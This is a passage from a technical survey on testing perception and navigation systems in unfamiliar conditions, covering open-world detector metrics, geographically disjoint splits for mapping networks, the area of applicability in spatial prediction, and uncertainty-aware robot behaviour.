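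Detectors can also be trained to draw boxes around unfamiliar objects. Ilyas and colleagues used an image generator to insert unusual objects into street scenes and trained a detector to label them as unknown. On RoadObstacle21, it found 85.2% of the obstacles, while a detector trained with VOS found 2.9%. As with pasted stand-ins in segmentation, some of the test objects may resemble the inserted ones. Their detector also started from COCO-pretrained weights.

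### How to get a good score with a bad detector

Unknown recall does not penalize false alarms. As Zhang and colleagues note, a detector could find almost everything by covering the image with a dense grid of boxes marked "unknown". They left two recent methods out of their comparison because these keep a varying number of boxes per image, up to 10,000 in one case. Ilyas and colleagues tested an ordinary detector by counting all its boxes as "unknown". On web photographs of unusual road scenes, it found 60.9% of the unknown objects, compared with 57.3% for their own method. But it also produced 6,772 false boxes, while their method produced 1,222.

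A fixed limit on boxes helps only partly, because detectors can divide it differently between known and unknown objects. In Task 1 of R-OWODB, the NEST detector had an unknown recall of 42.5% and the older RandBox 10.5%, both with at most 100 boxes per image. RandBox used an average of only 5.1 of them for unknown objects. When Zhang and colleagues limited NEST to the same number of unknown boxes, its recall fell to 12.2%, so most of its lead came from drawing more of these boxes.

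A detector with a very high confidence threshold can get a low A-OSE because it reports very few objects, and so makes few mistakes on unknown ones. Dividing A-OSE by the number of unknown objects doesn't change this, as LaRD's 0.7% on the farther unknowns shows.

WI partly prevents this trick by fixing the recall on known objects, but it makes a detector look more robust if it was already making many mistakes. Suppose a second detector also finds 800 known objects, but draws 2,000 boxes to do so, and makes the same 111 errors on the added images. Its precision falls from 0.40 to 0.38, so its WI is about 0.06, half that of the first detector. Doubling the number of similar unknown images also doubles WI, so any reported WI has to include the proportion of known and unknown images.

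Unknown precision favours detectors that rarely label objects as unknown. On the far COCO images, Faster R-CNN with the Mahalanobis score had an unknown precision of 100% but an unknown recall of 0.1%.

Reporting several measures together exposes most of these tricks. *Beyond Known Objects* (2026) reports unknown recall, WI and A-OSE alongside accuracy on the known classes. In its comparison, a detector called CAT does well on known classes but has low unknown recall and often labels unknown objects as known ones.

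Unknown recall, A-OSE, WI and accuracy on known classes together still don't measure how many false "unknown" boxes a detector produces. A detector that never gives an unknown object a known label could add a grid of "unknown" boxes to its normal output. It would then have a high unknown recall, an A-OSE and WI of zero, and unchanged accuracy on known classes. The results therefore need to include the number of unknown boxes per image. Testers can also take a random sample of the unknown boxes that match no annotation and check by hand how many contain a real object. If 60 of 200 do, about 30% of the apparent false alarms are correct detections that the annotators missed.

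## Splitting data by place so that test areas are new

Driving datasets normally keep training and test recordings separate, but recordings from different days can show the same street. This hardly matters for detecting vehicles, because the traffic changes between recordings. But lanes and kerbs stay in place, so a network that detects them may be tested on the same ones it saw in training.

The problem is best documented in online map construction, where a network uses a car's current sensor data to predict the lane dividers, road edges and pedestrian crossings around it, usually in a rectangle 60 m long and 30 m wide. The aim is to avoid needing a stored map. But a network that trained on the same street can recognise the buildings and reproduce the map it learned there. Testing how well it maps a new street therefore requires a geographically disjoint split, in which no test location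 appeared in training. Such a split does not by itself test whether the system detects that the street is new.

### Overlap in the standard datasets

*Localization Is All You Evaluate* (Lilja, Fu and colleagues, 2023) examines the two datasets that most of this research uses. nuScenes has 1,000 short recordings from Boston and Singapore, and Argoverse 2 has 1,000 from six US cities. The paper counts how many validation and test frames are within 5 m of a training frame.

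| Frames within 5 m of a training frame | Original split: validation / test | Near Extrapolation: validation / test |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 79.4% / 85.5% | 0.9% / 1.1% |
| Argoverse 2 | 45.0% / 41.9% | 0.0% / 0.0% |

Their replacement split, Near Extrapolation, tests on different streets in the same cities. They drew the regions by hand and put 70% of the data in training and 15% each in validation and test. Each set has frames from every city and from residential, commercial and industrial areas. Where a nuScenes recording crossed a border between regions, they cut it in two.

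They scored the predicted maps with mean average precision (mAP). A predicted line counts as correct if its Chamfer distance from a true line of the same class is below a threshold $\tau$. This distance is the average gap between each point on one line and the nearest point on the other. mAP is the mean of the average precision (AP) over all classes $c$ and thresholds:

$$\text{mAP} = \frac{1}{|C|\,|T|} \sum_{c \in C} \sum_{\tau \in T} \text{AP}_{c,\tau}$$

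$C$ contains three classes (dividers, edges and crossings) and $T$ contains three thresholds (0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 m), so mAP averages nine values. This is strict because a divider drawn 2 m from its true position counts as wrong at every threshold.

When Lilja and colleagues trained and tested the methods on Near Extrapolation instead of the original split, mAP fell by an average of more than 35 points on nuScenes and 12 on Argoverse 2. MapTRv2, a widely used mapping network, fell from 72.7 to 26.2 on nuScenes and from 65.3 to 55.2 on Argoverse 2.

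The methods kept the same ranking, but some conclusions about how to train them changed. Training MapTRv2 on four times as many frames from the same nuScenes recordings raised mAP by up to 24.9 points on the original split, but by at most 0.7 on Near Extrapolation. The extra frames showed the same streets from more positions, which helps a lot when the model is tested on those streets but hardly at all elsewhere.

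### Roads that no camera could see

Lilja and colleagues also show that a network trained on the original nuScenes split correctly drew a side road that was not visible in any camera image, and a lane divider hidden behind trucks and barriers. The network used images from a single moment, so it couldn't have used earlier views from the drive, and its prediction is hard to explain without memorization. The same network trained on Near Extrapolation drew neither feature.

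A single example could be a lucky guess, since road width and lane markings often suggest what lies behind a truck. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) measured the effect over thousands of scenes from NAVSIM, a benchmark for networks that plan a car's path directly from sensor data. The cameras could not see about 65% of the map area. With the original split, the planner DiffusionDrive predicted invisible road almost as accurately as visible road, with an overlap (IoU) of 0.65 for invisible road and 0.66 for visible road. With a disjoint split, these scores were 0.48 and 0.54. The networks trained on the original split also sometimes matched the map labels where the camera images showed something different.

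### Comparing models on the same streets

A fall in mAP between two splits may partly reflect harder test streets, so it doesn't measure memorization alone. Poh and colleagues avoided this problem by training each planner twice, on the original NAVSIM split and on a disjoint one, and scoring both versions on the same 7,941 scenes, which neither had trained on. Only the version trained on the original split could have trained on other drives through the same places. On that split, 89.6% of test scenes are within 4 m of a training scene.

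The table shows the change in NAVSIM's driving score, which has a maximum of 100, when the planner trains on the disjoint split.

| Planner | Each version on its own test set | Both versions on the same scenes |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | −2.1 | −6.1 |
| LTF | −0.3 | −3.8 |
| DrivoR | −1.4 | −3.4 |
| Ego-MLP (no cameras or lidar) | +2.3 | −1.5 |

Ego-MLP uses only the car's own motion, so it can't recognise a place. Its 2.3-point gain suggests that the change of scenes hid much of the loss in the first column. On the same scenes, DiffusionDrive lost 6.9 points where one of the original training drives had passed within 5 m in the same direction, and 0.7 elsewhere.

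In the one contrary result, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026, *Driving on Memory*) removed Pittsburgh from the training data and found no drop for DrivoR on a newer NAVSIM test, part of which uses re-rendered views. They concluded that memory was unlikely to explain planning performance. Poh and colleagues repeated the removal with recorded scenes only, and DiffusionDrive and LTF each lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one elsewhere. Ego-MLP also lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh, so part of the loss doesn't come from recognising streets. Poh and colleagues didn't repeat the removal with DrivoR or on re-rendered scenes, so both results may be right.

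### Remembered places and familiar road shapes

*Failure Modes for Deep Learning-Based Online Mapping* (Hubbertz, Han and Meisen, 2026) points out that overlapping and disjoint splits also differ in how familiar the road layouts are. Validation frames near a training frame tend to have more familiar layouts (a correlation of 0.72 on nuScenes). A mapping network could therefore do worse on a distant street because it has never seen that kind of junction, even if it hasn't memorized any particular place.

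They separated the two by matching. They divided the original validation frames into those within 5 m of a training frame and those further away, then selected frames from each group so that both had the same distribution of layout similarity to the training data. With $M$ as the median distance between predicted and true lines, the remaining effect of place is

$$O_{\text{loc}} = \frac{M_{\text{far}} - M_{\text{close}}}{M_{\text{close}}}$$

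For MapTRv2, the error was 25% larger on the distant frames in nuScenes and 7% larger in Argoverse 2. For another network, MapQR, the figures were 57% and 14%.

These are probably underestimates. A frame 6 m from a training frame counts as distant, although the training data included nearly all of the map to be predicted for it. *AerialFusionMapNet* (2026) instead divides the frames by whether training covered the area to be mapped. With a 100 × 50 m area, its network had an mAP of 90.1 inside the covered area and 39.3 outside. The outside group had only 202 frames, and the two groups weren't matched by road layout, so this gap is probably an overestimate.

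### Building a disjoint split

1. **Take the positions.** Put every frame's position into one coordinate system and measure the overlap in the existing split.
2. **Set a buffer distance.** Two frames 5 m apart ask for almost the same map. Rectangles of 60 × 30 m can share ground until their centres are 67 m apart, which is the length of the diagonal, and rectangles of 100 × 50 m until they are 112 m apart. Cameras see further than this, so a larger buffer is better if there is enough data.
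3. **Cluster the positions.** Link frames that are closer together than the buffer and treat each connected group as one place. In a dense city nearly everything links up, so the tester also has to draw borders through the road network, preferably across roads instead of along them, and discard the frames within the buffer.
4. **Assign whole clusters** to training, validation or test.
5. **Balance the sets** by city, road type, weather and time of day, swapping clusters where necessary.
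6. **Check the remaining overlap** at several distances. Then remove the test frames closest to the training area and see whether the score changes.

Lilja and colleagues left no buffer on nuScenes, but they checked the effect by removing test frames within 60 m of a training frame, which changed MapTRv2's mAP only from 26.2 to 25.8. Overlap figures also depend on the radius used. *Uncertainty-Instructed Structure Injection for Generalizable HD Map Construction* (2025) reports 11% overlap for a region-based nuScenes split, but this counts everything within 30 m, so it is not directly comparable with the 0.9% figure.

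Balancing the splits is difficult because all the data from a region has to stay together. Las Vegas makes up 33.5% of the test scenes in the original NAVSIM split and 55.6% in the disjoint split. Different disjoint splits of the same data also give different results. Hubbertz and colleagues trained MapTRv2 on two disjoint splits of Argoverse 2 and got an mAP of 49.5 on Near Extrapolation and 57.6 on the split from *StreamMapNet* (2023), so a paper has to name the split it used.

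### New streets and new cities

Near extrapolation means testing a model on new streets in cities that the training data covers, while far extrapolation means testing it in new cities, where road design, markings and buildings may differ. Lilja and colleagues recommend far extrapolation as the long-term target. They use cross-validation over groups of cities, because a single held-out city may be unusually easy or hard.

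| MapTRv2, mAP | Original | Near | Far (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 72.7 | 26.2 | 21.4 |
| Argoverse 2 | 65.3 | 55.2 | 45.5 |

In both versions of the nuScenes "far" test, models train on Boston and part of Singapore and are tested on other districts of Singapore, so the city isn't really new to them. Training only on Boston would make Singapore new, but would also add a switch to left-hand traffic. The Argoverse 2 figures are better evidence about new cities. There, moving from new streets to new cities lowers performance about as much as moving from old streets to new ones.

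### How far the field has changed

Disjoint splits are now common in mapping research, but not universal. *MapLightning* (Zheng, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) cites the overlap figures of 79.4% and 45.0%, uses Near Extrapolation as its main benchmark, and retrains six earlier methods on it. *D2HDMap* (2026) uses the StreamMapNet split. *ReSMap* (2026) puts its results on the original split in an appendix and warns that they may overestimate generalisation.

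Other papers still rely on the original split for at least part of their evidence. *PredMapNet* (2026) reports disjoint results in a separate table but uses the original split to test which of its components help. Lilja and colleagues found that this kind of conclusion can change with the split. *Unveiling the Hidden* (Kim, Seong and colleagues, 2024) used the official splits for its main experiments, and *DAMap* (2025) describes only the standard split, "following previous methods". After retraining on Near Extrapolation, DAMap scored 25.5 on nuScenes, slightly below the older MapTRv2 at 26.7.

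### Seen and unseen buildings

In indoor robotics, the building is a natural unit for splitting data. In Room-to-Room, a 2018 benchmark, a simulated robot must follow written directions through scanned buildings. The "seen" validation set has new routes through the training buildings, and the "unseen" set has routes through buildings absent from training. A much lower score on the unseen set suggests that the robot relies on knowing the building, although the unseen buildings may also be harder to navigate.

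Splitting by room would not be enough, because rooms in one building often share furniture, flooring and a floor plan. Flats in the same block may also share a floor plan, in which case it is safer to split by block. The precision of the result depends mostly on the number of buildings. A thousand routes through ten buildings can give a very precise score for those ten but little information about an eleventh. Confidence intervals should therefore come from resampling whole buildings, much as Poh and colleagues resampled whole drives.

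### When blocking is too pessimistic

Environmental scientists face the same problem when they use scattered field sites to predict properties such as soil type or plant diversity across a region. Ordinary cross-validation holds out sites at random, so it often tests a model on sites that are close to its training sites and tend to resemble them. Spatially blocked cross-validation divides the map into blocks and holds out one or more blocks at a time.

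Blocking can make a model look worse than it will be in use. Meyer, Milà and colleagues (2024) note in *The CAST Package for Training and Assessment of Spatial Prediction Models* that spatial cross-validation has shortcomings, especially when the field sites are spread randomly or regularly. If sites lie on a regular grid 10 km apart, for example, no point on the finished map is more than about 7 km from a site. But with blocks 100 km wide, the model has to predict sites up to about 50 km from its training data, which it never has to do when making the map.

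Meyer and colleagues propose making the test resemble the model's intended use. Their method, kNNDM, measures how far the points to be predicted are from their nearest field site, then chooses the groups to hold out so that the distances between test and training sites have a similar distribution. If the sites are clustered and the map covers a whole continent, the held-out groups are large and separate. If the sites already cover the region evenly, the result is close to random cross-validation.

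The same reasoning applies to cars. For a shuttle that will only ever drive streets in its training data, a disjoint split is too pessimistic, and some overlap is realistic. But a random split of old recordings would miss the risk that a network that has memorized a street will keep predicting the old layout after roadworks. The test needs recordings made after the training data, including some of streets that have changed.

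### Separating the place from what changes with it

A new city has new road layouts, but usually also different signs, vehicles and weather, and sometimes the data comes from a different camera. If mAP falls by 30 points, the tester can't tell from that number which of these differences is responsible. Using the same camera rig everywhere rules out the camera. Matching frames across cities can rule out other differences, for example by comparing only dry daytime frames of similar junctions. But matching works only for properties that someone has recorded, and it discards frames that have no match.

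A crossed design varies two factors independently. The original benchmark for CARLA, a driving simulator, did this by testing in a familiar and a new town, each in familiar and new weather. Here is an invented example for a mapping network trained in city A in dry weather:

| mAP | Dry | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| City A, new streets | 60 | 52 |
| City B | 45 | 30 |

Rain alone lowers the score by 8 points, and the new city alone lowers it by 15. Together they lower it by 30, 7 more than the sum, so rain does more harm in the unfamiliar city. If researchers had compared only dry streets in city A with rainy streets in city B, they would have found the 30-point drop and might have attributed all of it to the city.

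Recorded data rarely covers every combination this well. Within each city, Poh and colleagues compared model versions trained on two different splits, both at places a training drive had passed and at places none had. For DiffusionDrive, the gap between the two versions was 6.1 points larger at visited places than at unvisited ones in Singapore, 5.3 in Boston and 13.4 in Pittsburgh. Because these comparisons were made within cities, the different mix of cities in the two splits can't explain the result. In Las Vegas, only 41 scenes had no earlier drive nearby, too few for a useful estimate. A simulator can supply missing scenes, but the result then depends on how well it reproduces the real city, so recording the missing combination is usually better.

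## Testing whether a system recognises an unfamiliar area

A geographically disjoint split measures how much accuracy a system loses in a new area, but not whether its output warns of the loss. To check for a warning, the tester runs the system through the area, records its uncertainty and error at each location, and sees whether the two rise together. As in other tests, the tester has to set the warning threshold using familiar data.

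Here is an invented result for a segmentation network:

| Area | Pixels labelled wrongly | Pixels flagged as uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Home district | 8% | 5% |
| Neighbouring suburb | 12% | 9% |
| Industrial estate | 30% | 10% |
| Forest road | 34% | 31% |

Both columns rank the areas in the same order, so their rank correlation is 1. But on the industrial estate, even if every flagged pixel is wrong, at least two thirds of the wrong pixels are unflagged. The forest road looks better, although the table doesn't show whether the flagged pixels are the wrong ones. A tester therefore has to compare uncertainty with error both between areas and within each area.

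The test compares the system's uncertainty with its error rather than with a list of new places, because flagging a whole suburb just for being new would produce mostly false alarms.

### Three kinds of unexplored area

An area can be unexplored because the system has never visited it, because something blocks the view of it, or because the system has never driven on that type of surface. These causes can occur separately. For example, a robot can't see behind a closed door even in its usual building, and a car can drive on snow for the first time even on a familiar road. The tester has to measure errors differently in each case.

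| Unexplored area | Example | How the tester measures errors |
|---|---|---|
| Place never visited | a city missing from the training data | label recordings made there |
| Part of the scene not yet observed | the room behind a half-open door | store the prediction, then go and look |
| Surface never driven on | a robot's first gravel slope | drive on it and measure slip or speed |

A robot can keep a record of its errors at places it has already visited. *Learning for Robot Decision Making under Distribution Shift* (Paudel, 2022) describes a system by Gurău and colleagues that stores how well a robot detected pedestrians at each location. On later visits, the system weighs how bad each possible outcome would be and either lets the robot drive or hands control to a person. It can also apply a record to a new location that looks similar. That step needs the most testing, because streets that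 look alike in a photograph can differ in how hard it is to detect pedestrians there.

### The area of applicability

For maps predicted from scattered field sites, environmental scientists have an explicit rule for deciding where a model is out of its depth. The model's inputs, called predictors, are properties such as temperature and rainfall that are known everywhere on the map. Meyer and Pebesma (2021), in *Predicting into unknown space*, define the area of applicability (AOA) as the part of the map where the training data enabled the model to learn and where its cross-validation error should hold. They calculate it from a dissimilarity index (DI):

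1. Subtract each predictor's training mean and divide by its standard deviation.
2. Multiply each predictor by its importance in the model, so that a predictor the model ignores can't make a location look unfamiliar.
3. Find the distance $d_k$ from location $k$ to the nearest training point in this weighted space.
4. Divide by $\bar d$, the mean distance between all pairs of training points.

$$\text{DI}_k = \frac{d_k}{\bar d}$$

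An index of 0 means that the location has the same predictor values as some training point. The index does not depend on geographic distance, so a mountain next to a training site can have a higher index than a valley in another country.

The threshold comes from the training data. Each training point gets its own index, but the calculation uses only neighbours from other cross-validation folds. With $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ as the lower and upper quartiles of these values, the threshold is

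$$Q_3 + 1.5\,(Q_3 - Q_1)$$

Suppose a new location is 3.0 from its nearest training point and the mean distance between training points is 2.0. Its index is 3.0 / 2.0 = 1.5. If the lower and upper quartiles of the training points' index values are 0.2 and 0.4, the threshold is 0.4 + 1.5 × (0.4 − 0.2) = 0.7. The location's index is above this threshold, so the location is outside the AOA.

The method has several variants. Meyer and Pebesma describe the threshold as the highest training value left after removing outliers, which could be slightly below 0.7 in this example. A 2020 preprint of their paper used the 95th percentile of the training values instead. The software package *waywiser* (Mahoney, 2023) scales the data separately in each cross-validation fold so that held-out points don't affect the scaling, which makes the index and the threshold slightly higher. Meyer and Pebesma also suggest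 fitting a curve that converts the index into an expected error, so that users can choose a limit that suits the accuracy they need.

### Tests on simulated maps

Checking the AOA requires the true value at every point on the map, so the preprint used simulated data. In each of 972 tasks, a formula generated an invented quantity across Europe from six climate variables. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, trained on 25 to 100 random points and then predicted the quantity from 19 climate variables. With the 95th percentile as the threshold, the error inside the AOA differed from the cross-validation error by 0.002 on average. But Meyer and Pebesma had chosen this threshold from six candidates using the same 972 tasks, so the close match is partly a result of that selection.

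One task examined in detail had 50 training points and true values between 0 and 1. Cross-validation gave a root mean square error (RMSE) of 0.08.

| Part of the map | True RMSE | Correlation of predicted and true values |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.10 | 0.92 |
| Inside the AOA | 0.07 | 0.97 |
| Outside the AOA | 0.38 | 0.16 |

The three errors imply that only about 4% of the map was outside the AOA. The predictions there were nearly useless, but they barely raised the average error for the whole map.

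Across this map, the index correlated at 0.71 with the size of the true error, or 0.62 without the importance weights. A more common measure of uncertainty, the disagreement among the forest's trees, did not follow the errors. This is a known weakness of random forests. The trees' predictions level off beyond the range of the training data, so their disagreement does not grow with distance from that data.

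The choice of cross-validation folds affects both the error estimate and the area it applies to. In a second example, the training points came in 50 tight clusters of ten. With random folds, cross-validation gave an RMSE of 0.021, and the true RMSE inside the AOA was 0.024. With whole clusters as folds, the estimate was 0.039 and the true RMSE was 0.043, over a considerably larger AOA. Both estimates were about right for their own areas, but applying the 0.021 to the larger area would have understated the error by about half.

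In *Estimation of local training data point densities*, Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2025) ran a similar simulation with folds designed to resemble the prediction task. With 100 random training points, the cross-validation RMSE was 0.05, and the true RMSE was 0.10 over the whole map and 0.044 inside the AOA. With ten clusters of ten points, the cross-validation RMSE was 0.11, which matched the true RMSE over the whole map but was too high for the AOA, where the true RMSE was 0.078. Both times, the true error was lower inside the AOA than over the whole map, but the cross-validation error wasn't always an accurate estimate of the error inside the AOA.

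### What the dissimilarity index misses

Schumacher and colleagues object mainly that the index uses only the nearest training point. A location close to a single unusual training point can have the same index as a location with eight similar training points around it, although the prediction for the second location has much better support. They therefore count the training points within the threshold distance. In their simulations, predictions tended to be more accurate where the count was higher.

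Meyer and Pebesma list further problems in the preprint. Replacing rainfall with its logarithm wouldn't affect a random forest's predictions, but it would change the distances and so the AOA. A high index doesn't guarantee a large error, because the model may happen to extrapolate correctly. The simulations also suit the method, since the climate variables fully determine the quantity to be predicted. On a real map, two valleys could have identical climates but different soils because farmers fertilised only one. The index would be the same for both, no matter how wrong the prediction was for one of them.

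A vision system takes pixels as input instead of a short list of predictors, so the distances have to be computed from a network's features. The index then resembles the Mahalanobis score and fails in the same way when the features don't separate new things from known ones.

The rule about folds is useful for driving data. If a tester assigns video frames to folds at random, the nearest neighbour of each frame is usually the one recorded a moment earlier. The training distances will be tiny, which makes the threshold so low that the system will flag almost every new street. Using whole streets or districts as folds avoids this.

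### From London to the Scottish Highlands

Williams and colleagues tested whether a model is more uncertain where it makes errors. They used images from London, the New Forest in southern England, and the Scottish Highlands, which are progressively less like the Cityscapes training images. They labelled over 700 images across the three areas and measured how well each method separated correctly classified pixels from misclassified ones, shown in the table as AUROC.

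| Method | London | New Forest | Highlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 0.723 | 0.686 | 0.674 |
| Ensemble of five networks (entropy) | 0.630 | 0.645 | 0.629 |
| Monte Carlo dropout (mutual information) | 0.755 | 0.774 | 0.725 |
| γ-SSL | 0.895 | 0.880 | 0.776 |
| γ-SSL, trained on London first | – | 0.880 | 0.859 |

Monte Carlo dropout runs the same network several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the outputs vary. It did better than the ensemble in all three areas. γ-SSL, the paper's proposed method, learns from unlabelled images by checking whether the network gives a pixel the same label after changes to the image such as cropping or recolouring. If the label changes, training pushes the network to mark the pixel as uncertain.

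The unlabelled images came from the same area as the test, so γ-SSL had already trained on pictures of the Highlands when it was tested there. Its results show what a company could achieve by first sending a camera car through a new area, which is cheap compared with labelling. Testing how the method would do in an area nobody had filmed would require training it on unlabelled images from London and the New Forest only, then running it in the Highlands.

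The paper also reports the largest share of pixels that each method handled safely, meaning that it either accepted a correct label or flagged a wrong one. In the Highlands, one feature-based method reached 64.9% by flagging nearly every pixel, and softmax did only slightly better, at 65.7%. In London, the same feature-based method reached 62.5% by accepting everything. Readers can spot both cases because the paper also lists the share of pixels that were correct and accepted, which was 0% for this method in the Highlands. All these figures are best-case, because Williams and colleagues used the test labels to pick the best threshold for each area.

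AUROC here compares pixels within one area, so a method could score well in both London and the Highlands without being more uncertain overall in the Highlands. To measure whether it is more uncertain there, the tester has to fix the threshold on Cityscapes and report the share of pixels flagged in each area, as in the invented table.

### Slowing down in unfamiliar places

A robot also has to respond to a warning that an area is unfamiliar. *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection* (Richter and Roy, 2017) describes a robot with two ways of judging how fast it could safely go. One was a neural network that predicted the risk of collision from camera images, and the other was a cautious fallback rule that made no use of learned experience. A second network compressed and reconstructed each image. A large reconstruction error meant that the image was unlike the training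 images, so the robot used the fallback rule.

In familiar types of environment, the robot drove 50% faster than with a safe baseline policy. In new ones, it returned to its cautious behaviour and collected more training data. Both results are needed to rule out a detector that flags everything, which would have removed the speed gain, or one that flags nothing, which would have left the robot driving fast in places its network didn't know. A fuller test would also run the robot in new places with the detector switched off, to check whether slowing down there prevents collisions.

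Reconstruction error depends on how an image looks, which may have little to do with whether the driving network will fail. New posters in a familiar corridor could raise the error without making driving harder, and a blank wall is easy to reconstruct even in an unfamiliar building. *Task-Aware Novelty Detection for Visual-based Deep Learning in Autonomous Systems*, by Chen, Yoon and Shao, addresses this kind of problem by basing novelty detection on what the driving model has learned.

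*Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* (Rabiee and Biswas, 2023) describes a way to predict perception errors directly. The robot checks its perception against other sensors and against its own earlier and later measurements. If two depth estimates for the same wall disagree, for example, at least one is wrong. A second model learns from these checks which images tend to produce errors, so nobody has to label data. It can also learn to predict errors caused by glare or shadows in familiar places, which a novelty detector may miss. The paper applies the method to stereo depth estimation and to visual mapping and localisation.

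This approach can't learn about an error that all the sensors share, such as a glass door that both a camera and a laser scanner miss. It also improves as the robot gathers data in a place, so its accuracy may be much lower on the first visit than after a week. A test of unfamiliar areas should therefore report first-visit results separately, measured before any learning there. The tester also needs independent measurements of the errors, to avoid evaluating the model with the same consistency checks used to train it.

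### Rooms the robot hasn't looked into

Some robots predict the parts of a building they can't see yet. For instance, a network trained on many floor plans can fill in the likely shape of a corridor that continues past the edge of the image. In *Uncertainty-driven Planner for Exploration and Navigation*, Georgakis and colleagues (2022) train an ensemble of networks to complete a map of free and occupied space from the robot's depth camera. They use disagreement between the networks as the measure of uncertainty.

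When exploring, the robot picks the path with the most uncertainty, because it can learn the most there. When heading for a particular point, it combines the uncertainty with the predicted chance that each path is clear. A robot can therefore explore well with a rough measure of uncertainty that only directs it towards unseen rooms, so a good exploration score is weak evidence that the uncertainty is accurate.

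A robot's predictions about an unseen area can be tested directly because the robot can go there and look. The tester stores the predicted map and its uncertainty at each step, waits until the robot has seen the missing part, and compares the predictions with what the robot saw. Each unseen map cell counts once, as a right or wrong prediction with a known uncertainty. The tester should break down the results by distance from the visible area, since predicting the next half metre of a wall is much easier than predicting the shape of the next room.

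The test buildings also have to be new, because a network that has memorised a floor plan would be confident and right, like the mapping networks that drew hidden roads. In a new building, the networks may agree on a wrong guess because they all trained on similar houses. The ensemble's low scores in the street tests suggest this could be a problem, although segmenting visible pixels is a different task.

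### Ground the robot has never driven on

A clear camera image of a surface may not show whether a wheel will grip it. In *Safe Robot Navigation via Multi-Modal Anomaly Detection*, Wellhausen and colleagues (2020) point out that classifiers trained to separate safe from unsafe ground tend to be overconfident on surfaces missing from their training data. They instead train an anomaly detector on terrain the robot has already crossed, using that terrain as its examples of normal ground, so nobody has to collect examples of every dangerous surface.

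*EVORA* (Cai, Ancha and colleagues, 2023) uses evidential learning, in which a network estimates how much training data supports each of its predictions. The network predicts how well the vehicle will grip the ground, and the planner penalises paths where little data supports the prediction. This separates uncertainty due to variation in grip from uncertainty due to missing data. Grip on familiar gravel may vary from metre to metre, and the network can learn how much it varies, but it can't learn this for a surface missing from the training data.

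The tester needs to hold at least one surface out of training, such as sand for a robot trained on grass and tarmac. The tester also needs to measure what happens on that surface, because unfamiliar ground can be safe. If the robot avoids ten unfamiliar patches and eight of them turn out to be firm, it detected novelty correctly ten times, but only two of the detours were useful. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much worse it is to get stuck than to take a detour.

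### When the robot's reactions change what it sees

All of these tests can give misleading results if the tester relies on recorded drives. A robot that reacts to its own uncertainty takes different paths from those in the recordings, so it sees objects from different positions. *Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) calls this closed-loop distribution shift. Suppose a detector misses 2% of chairs seen from the front and 20% of those seen from the side. If 90% of the views in the recordings are from the front, its average miss rate is 3.8%. The tester adds a safety margin based on this figure, and the robot now drives around chairs instead of towards them. If half its views are then from the side, the miss rate rises to 11%, even though the rooms and the detector are the same.

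Dixit and colleagues avoid the problem by calibrating for the worst viewpoint in each room. For calibration room $i$, let $A_i$ be the space that the obstacles really occupy and $B_{s,i}$ the space covered by the detector's boxes from robot position $s$. The room's score is the smallest margin $q$ that makes the enlarged boxes cover every obstacle from every position:

$$U_i = \min\{\, q : A_i \subseteq B_{s,i} + \Delta_q \ \text{for all } s \,\}$$

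Here $\Delta_q$ enlarges each box by $q$ on every side. In practice, the paper checks a fixed sample of positions. It then chooses a margin large enough for most of the rooms using conformal prediction, a method that turns such scores into a statistical guarantee. With 400 rooms and a target of 85%, the basic version takes the 341st smallest score. The paper uses a slightly stricter value, so that the guarantee holds for 99% of the sets of rooms that could have been drawn. Since the margin covers every position, it stays valid whichever path the planner chooses.

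They compared this with a calibration that averaged over positions as well as rooms. In 100 new simulated rooms, the averaged version exceeded the permitted rate of missed obstacles at every setting they tried, while theirs stayed below it. They also ran a four-legged robot through 30 arrangements of chairs in a real room:

| Calibration | Margin on each side | Trials with a missed obstacle | Trials without a collision |
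|---|---|---|---|
| Worst position | 0.73 m | not stated in the main results | 90% |
| Average over positions | 0.02 m | 100% | 50% |

A margin of 0.73 m makes every box almost 1.5 m wider, which could easily block an 8 m room full of chairs. The robot gets through because it counts as blocked only the space where the boxes from all its views overlap, so the blocked area shrinks as it moves. Its success rate of 90% (27 of 30 trials) is above the 85% target, but is compatible with a true rate from about 73% to 98%.

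The guarantee covers new rooms only if they come from the same distribution as the calibration rooms. It would not cover a warehouse if all the calibration rooms were in homes, and because the margin is fixed, the system would not signal the difference. The method also assumes that obstacles don't move, but people move and react to the robot. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates* (2018), a simulated robot gives pedestrians more room when their behaviour is new to it. A replay of recorded pedestrians couldn't test this properly, because they would walk the same way whatever the robot did.

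A robot that avoids every place where it is uncertain collects few measurements there, so the tester can't tell from its log whether the uncertainty was justified. The tester therefore needs two runs through the new area. In one, a person steers the robot along a planned route that includes the places it would avoid, so the tester can compare its uncertainty with its errors. In the other, the robot drives itself, so the tester can measure collisions and detours and check whether the robot's reactions took it to viewpoints that the steered run didn't cover.

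## Scoring a test and comparing detectors

The tester has to set a detector's threshold before looking at the test unknowns, because nobody using the system will have them.

### Setting the threshold

Testers usually set the threshold $\tau$ at the 5th percentile of the scores of known validation images, so that the detector accepts 95% of them. The share of other known images above that threshold has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points with 1,000 validation images and about 2.2 with 100. The share can shift much more if the images come from another season or camera. If the detector accepts only 88% of the known test images, it raises more than twice as many false alarms as planned, so the tester should report the acceptance rate on the test images as well as the 95% target.

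Some researchers tune the threshold on the test set. *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* (2022) criticises work that does this to maximise the F1 score and then reports only the best value. Such a score is an upper limit that a working system is unlikely to reach.

A compromise is to choose the threshold using stand-in unknowns whose classes are not in the test. *Open-Set Vein Biometric Recognition with Deep Metric Learning* (2026) uses people in its dataset who are not enrolled in the system as the stand-ins. It suggests choosing a threshold that keeps false positives on them below a limit, or one that maximises a criterion such as AUROC. The first option works, but AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it can't be used to choose one.

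*COSTARR* (2025) uses Operational Open-Set Accuracy, which measures accuracy at a threshold predicted before deployment. *SmoothOperator* (2026) omits this metric because the metric needs a surrogate set of unknowns, often from another dataset. This is a reasonable concern. If the surrogates are house numbers, a low threshold will reject nearly all of them but may accept most unknown animals. Setting the threshold from known images alone avoids this problem, but it controls only the false-alarm rate, not the miss rate.

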